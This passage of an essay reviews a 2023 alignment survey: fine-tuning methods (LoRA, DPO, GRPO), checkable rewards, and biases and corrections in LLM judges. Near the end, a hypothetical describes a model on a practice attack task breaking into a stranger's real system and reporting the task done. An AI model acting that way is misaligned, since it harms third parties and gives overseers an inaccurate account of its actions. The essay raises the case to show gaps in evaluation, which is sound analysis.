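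Wang and colleagues warn that LoRA may learn too little, citing a study where it did worse than full fine-tuning on the same instructions. John Schulman tested this more carefully in 2025 in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. He varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each update) for each setup. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction datasets of ordinary size. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for its few parameters to fit, when the batches were large, or when he applied it only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper had recommended.

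The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Using the same rate for both would make LoRA look worse than it is, which may explain some of the earlier results. Schulman also calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much computing per pass as full fine-tuning, because it doesn't calculate an update for the large matrix.

His comparison for supervised training measured loss, not the quality of the answers, and two models with the same loss can still differ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures. Still, LoRA is a much safer choice for a developer on a small budget than it seemed in 2023.

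### What open developers used in mid-2023

The survey's table of 27 aligned models lists how each was trained:

| Training method | Models |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 18 |
| LoRA or QLoRA | 5 |
| Preferences expressed in words | 2 |
| Learning to revise answers | 1 |
| Ranking | 1 |
| PPO | 0 |

LoRA changes which parameters the developer trains, not what the model learns from, so at least 22 of the 27 models learned only by imitating examples. Wombat, the only one trained with a ranking method, used ratings from ChatGPT.

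The open models in the table mostly skipped the part of RLHF that uses preferences. They could do without it because most of them imitated OpenAI's models, which had already gone through RLHF, and so picked up some of its effects indirectly. PPO was difficult and expensive, and DPO was only eight weeks old when the survey appeared. But Meta used PPO for Llama 2, which came out the same month as the survey, so the table doesn't show that PPO was useless or that only closed labs could run it.

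### Comparing methods on a fixed budget

Wang and colleagues suspected that relying on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone might take far more data and computing than learning from preferences. They didn't have evidence for this, so they called for comparisons with fixed amounts of data and training time, such as 10,000 instructions and five hours.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) comes fairly close to what they wanted. Li ran about 240 training runs on Qwen models with the same code, for roughly $700 in total, and tested them mainly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One of the methods was a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as a simpler variant of PPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it needs no value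 model.

The starting model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, solved 31% of the problems. DPO raised this to 49%, SFT to 54% and GRPO to 58%, but GRPO took about six times as long as SFT. On an even smaller model, GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and did slightly worse than the best of them. These results are evidence against the suspicion raised in the survey, at least for small models and maths. The comparison isn't a clean test, because SFT used the dataset's correct solutions while DPO used pairs of the model's own attempts.

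At 7 billion parameters, the order reversed. SimPO, a variant of DPO that had been the worst method at 1.5 billion, came first with 86%, and SFT scored 76%, barely above the starting model. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but much of it seems to come from formatting, because the main score counts an answer only if it is in exactly the right form. Based on Li's figures for more lenient scoring, SimPO would get about 81% and SFT about 80%.

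Li also compared 20 variants of the DPO loss and found none significantly better than the original. I would be careful with this result because the best variant was 4 points ahead. With only five runs per variant and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the comparison could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

How recently the model wrote the answers it learns from seems to matter more than the exact loss function. Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and changed only how often the model wrote new answers to learn from, from writing them all before training began (offline) to writing new ones for every update (online). They trained separate models on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on real chat requests, where a reward model scored the answers.

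| Training | Correct on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% |

This is probably because, as the model changes, the answers in a fixed dataset look less and less like what it would write now, so it gets no feedback on its current mistakes. Refreshing the dataset every ten updates captured most of the benefit, and it lets developers generate many answers in parallel. But Lanchantin and colleagues didn't give each method the same amount of computing, so their results don't show which is best for someone with five hours of computing time.

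This also helps explain a disagreement about PPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO and its relatives usually perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They gave each of 17 algorithms the same computing budget, over 3,500 runs in all, and measured how often the trained 2-billion-parameter model beat the model it started from. DPO won 69% of the time on both summarisation and helpful-and-harmless dialogue, GRPO won 75% and 68%, and PPO won only 58% and 59%.

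However, their version of DPO was online, so it had the advantage of training on newly generated answers, which DPO normally lacks. The win rates come from 200 prompts and a judge that was correct about 70% of the time, so they are too noisy to show whether DPO or GRPO did better. PPO did worse on both tasks, and noise is a less likely explanation for that. On this evidence, the survey was right that PPO was worth replacing, but offline training was not the best replacement for developers who could generate new answers during training.

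### Rewards that a program can check

The survey divides preference training into online and offline methods, and both start from somebody's judgement of which answer is better. Some tasks don't need this judgement because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and give a reward of 1 or 0.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest form of GRPO each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes the reasoning that led to the correct attempts more likely, and nobody has to write out or grade that reasoning. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

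DeepSeek used this method at scale for DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. A related model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Schulman estimates that each attempt supplies only about one bit of information, which would explain why LoRA matched full fine-tuning in his reinforcement learning experiments even at rank 1.

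The survey has no class for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This is online training, but it uses no preference data and no reward model. Wang and colleagues listed GSM8K and several coding tests of this kind only as ways to evaluate a finished model. Such problems have since become training material, and the RLHF textbook describes reasoning models as trained primarily with reinforcement learning. According to the textbook, the resulting investment will likely draw developers back to reinforcement learning for preferences too.

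Checkable rewards avoid the errors of a reward model, but they cover only part of what people ask for. Even within maths, Lanchantin and colleagues had to leave out proofs, which their program couldn't check, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Most chat requests have no correct answer, so developers still need preferences to train on them. Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at the other. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat requests, the model's score on Math500 fell from 47% to 35%. Training on both kinds together raised it to 57% and gave slightly better results on open-ended requests than chat training alone. DeepSeek likewise trained R1 on both.

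## How aligned models are evaluated

Wang and colleagues divide the tests for a finished model into two kinds. Closed sets have fixed answers that a program can mark, as with GSM8K's maths problems, MMLU's questions in 57 subjects and HumanEval's Python tasks. Open-ended sets contain requests with no single right answer. Vicuna-80 has 80 such questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat those of text-davinci-003. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. In one, the model writes a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

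GSM8K is now so easy that *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Yubo Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used it as a control. Across twelve conversations, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, gave the right final answer in all 108 replies, even though the user kept challenging it. The sample is small, but problems this easy for a mid-sized model will hardly distinguish between the leading ones.

Closed-set benchmarks also miss most of what instruction training does. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. This raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3, but its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The larger LLaMA-13B, with no such training, scored 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have picked the worse assistant.

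### Grading by people and Elo ratings

Annotators can grade an answer to an open-ended question by putting it in one of four classes, from acceptable to unacceptable. Wang and colleagues warn that annotators apply such scales differently, which is why many developers ask them to choose the better of two answers instead. But the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, from 10 for five models to 1,225 for fifty.

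Elo ratings, which come from chess, let developers rank models without comparing every pair equally often. The expected score of model A against model B depends on the gap between their ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose a model with an Elo rating of 1000 beats one rated 1100, with K = 32. The lower-rated model's expected score was 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36, so it gains 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20.5 points and the other model loses as many. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only 11.5. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) computed them 10,000 times in random orders. Elo also ranks models only against each other, so a model that invents facts can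 still come first if the others do too.

### How biased LLM judges are

Paying people to compare answers is expensive, but verdicts from a cheaper AI judge can depend on the order of the answers. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a person's verdicts on 80 pairs cost $30 and GPT-4's cost $2. GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to the 80 Vicuna questions in both orders. Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. GPT-4's verdict changed on 37 questions, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. ChatGPT, as a judge, tended to favour the second answer and changed its verdict on 66 questions.

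The order of the answers matters most when they are about equally good. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca, swapping the order changed only 4 of its 80 verdicts. Some later judges are still sensitive to order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Others are less sensitive. JEV, the commercial judge that Yubo Li and colleagues tested, changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, or about 5%.

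Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favor longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy before the original. This made the answers longer but added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the longer answers higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time.

Wu and Aji set length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answers to 40 questions, with different lengths and different kinds of mistake, and edited them by hand. Crowd workers, experts and LLM judges then compared the versions. In a second round, the judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings:

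| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Correct, about 100 words, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 1018 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 794 |

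GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and fluent answers with major errors above correct ones in bad grammar. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated all three correct versions in the table above the two faulty ones. People showed the same bias, although the Huawei survey describes it as a bias of LLM judges. GPT-4 had the strongest preference for longer answers and the experts had the weakest, but the crowd workers rated even long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and splitting the question into three parts hardly helped them.

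The survey also states that LLMs favour their own answers, and credits this discovery to Zheng and colleagues, who concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed. They found that GPT-4's answers won 10% more often with GPT-4 as the judge than with people, and that Claude-v1's won 25% more often with Claude-v1 as the judge. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the judges also favoured some other models.

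### How well the corrections work

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. This removes the advantage of coming first but leaves many ties. Peiyi Wang and colleagues instead averaged the scores from both orders and had the judge write its explanation before its scores. The standard prompt put the scores first, so the explanation could not influence them.

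Accuracy meant agreement with the majority verdict of three of the researchers. GPT-4 started at 52.7%. Having it give reasons before its verdict raised this to 56.5%, averaging three such attempts raised it to 58.7%, and adding three more with the order of the answers swapped raised it to 62.5%. Six attempts without swapping reached 60.9%, so part of the gain came from asking more often. The three people averaged 71.7%, which is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the majority.

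Asking a model to reason before it grades helps more when an answer is simply right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own but was misled by the answers it was reading. Asking it to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3.

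### Dividing the work between people and models

Wang and colleagues propose that people and LLM judges evaluate models jointly, each taking the tasks they do better, but don't say which tasks those are. Later studies give a partial answer.

The best-known result in favour of LLM judges is that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Including ties and inconsistent verdicts lowers these figures to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but that rate was not very high.

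Model judges do well on narrow questions with clear criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models checked answers to professional questions against detailed lists of requirements. The best models' agreement with the experts was about 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two experts was 0.589. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that, on all three of its scores, judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves.

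LLM judges do worse on matters of taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on the quality of the work, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found a similar split in a small set of mostly contested cases. The majority of judges matched the majority of people on 54 of 55 comparisons of particular attributes, but on only 13 of 22 overall preferences. So models can identify the same differences between two answers as people do, but weigh them differently.

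*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes the opposite, that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. The review relies on studies like MT-Bench, which mix taste with correctness. The *Geometry* result is better evidence because it comes from changing only the question while keeping the judges, the people and the answers the same.

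Judges also have trouble when they must work out the right answer. A judge based on GPT-4o scored 56.57% on the hard pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), where guessing would score 50%. In 2026, JEV came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict was evident from the text, but fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles. For such tasks, a stronger model or a program that checks the answer may be more useful than an ordinary annotator.

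### Sending only the hard cases to people

The work can also be divided between GPT-4 and people by item. In 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair of responses several times in both orders, then sent people the 20% of pairs on which its verdicts varied most. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the average person's.

About two thirds of the gain would be expected even if the pairs given to people had been chosen at random. People settled 16 of the 80 pairs (20%) by majority opinion, which was also the answer key, so all 16 would count as correct. This raised the number of correct pairs by 9. GPT-4 had been wrong on 30 of the 80, so 16 pairs picked at random would have included about 6 of its mistakes, about 3 fewer than the selection rule found.

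Newer systems rely on the judge's confidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge gives a verdict when its confidence is high, searches the web when it is low, and flags the item for a person if it stays low. Yubo Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with a stronger model, GPT-6, in place of the person. Their judge, JEV, gives a probability for each possible verdict, and they sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6 and accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher than with GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of harder questions, they had to send 74% to match GPT-6, so the savings depend heavily on the material.

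A model's stated confidence is not always a good guide to its accuracy. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average stated confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information and its predictions were poor, but 14.8 when the description was detailed and its predictions were nearly perfect.

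Lail also points out that a judge can be uncertain for two reasons: it may lack information about what people think, in which case asking them helps, or people may disagree, in which case more labels will only confirm that. He tested a way to separate the two on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Sending experts the tenth of the items where the judge most lacked information removed 83% more error than sending those with the most uncertainty overall. But picking the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well and doesn't require a model of the judge.

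A developer who only wants to know how good a model is on average doesn't need every verdict to be right. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having an LLM judge rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item where the judge predicts human ratings badly. The human sample is then used to correct the overall estimate. This is probably the most practical version of the survey's idea, because human ratings remain the standard but people don't have to read everything.

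### What the survey's authors did next

Several researchers who wrote the survey later worked on evaluation, mostly on improving LLM judges. In *FollowBench*, Yuxin Jiang, Yufei Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the vague question of which answer is better with a list of requirements. They start with a simple request, such as recommending five films, and add up to five constraints one at a time. The films must first be Chinese, then also date from before 1990, and so on. GPT-4 met the constraint in 84.7% of cases when there was only one, and met all five in 61.9%.

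GPT-4 checked the constraints that a program couldn't, using a prompt that showed how the request had grown step by step. A judge's reliability evidently depends a lot on how precise its prompt is. On 100 cases, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time with the full prompt, 79% without the step-by-step history, and 67% with a general prompt that asked for a quality score.

In *RevisEval* (2024), Qiyuan Zhang, Yufei Wang and colleagues had the judging model improve an answer, then use the improved version as a reference for grading the original. GPT-4's average accuracy on three sets of human preferences rose from 74.9% to 78.1%. The share of its verdicts that changed when the answers switched order fell from 10.3% to 5.9% on MT-Bench, but stayed at about 20% on AlpacaFarm.

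Much the same team wrote *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (2025). The "crowd" consists of extra answers written by other language models. The judge compares the two candidates with these answers, notes where the candidates fall short, and uses the notes to decide. This raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 73.6% to 80.3%. In both methods, people supply only the labels that the judge has to match, so a judge could also score well by sharing the annotators' bias toward long answers.

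### What the tests leave unmeasured

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work "largely neglects safety", but they expect that a different prompt would let the same judges grade honesty and harmlessness. This might work for harm that is visible in an answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. But the judge sees only the text, so if a model writes that it has checked its sources, the judge usually can't tell whether it did.

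The gap is wider for models that act on their own. Suppose a company asks a model to attack a practice network, and a mistake in the setup leaves the model connected to the internet. The model breaks into a stranger's system, ignores the signs that the system is real, and reports that it has finished the task.

None of the survey's tests could have revealed this. The models were following an instruction, and a judge comparing their final reports might well have preferred the one from the model that got furthest. Anthropic's investigation also has limits, because it covers a handful of incidents and Anthropic was examining its own models. Unlike MT-Bench, which anyone can rerun, it produces no score for comparing models.

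The survey's approach to evaluation can be defended because its aim was to measure how useful a model is to its users. In July 2023, that mostly meant how good the model's written answers were, and a person read each answer before acting on it. Open-ended questions and careful comparisons were a sensible way to test this, and they still are for chatbots. Usefulness to the user is too narrow a measure for a model that acts on its own, because its actions can harm other people.
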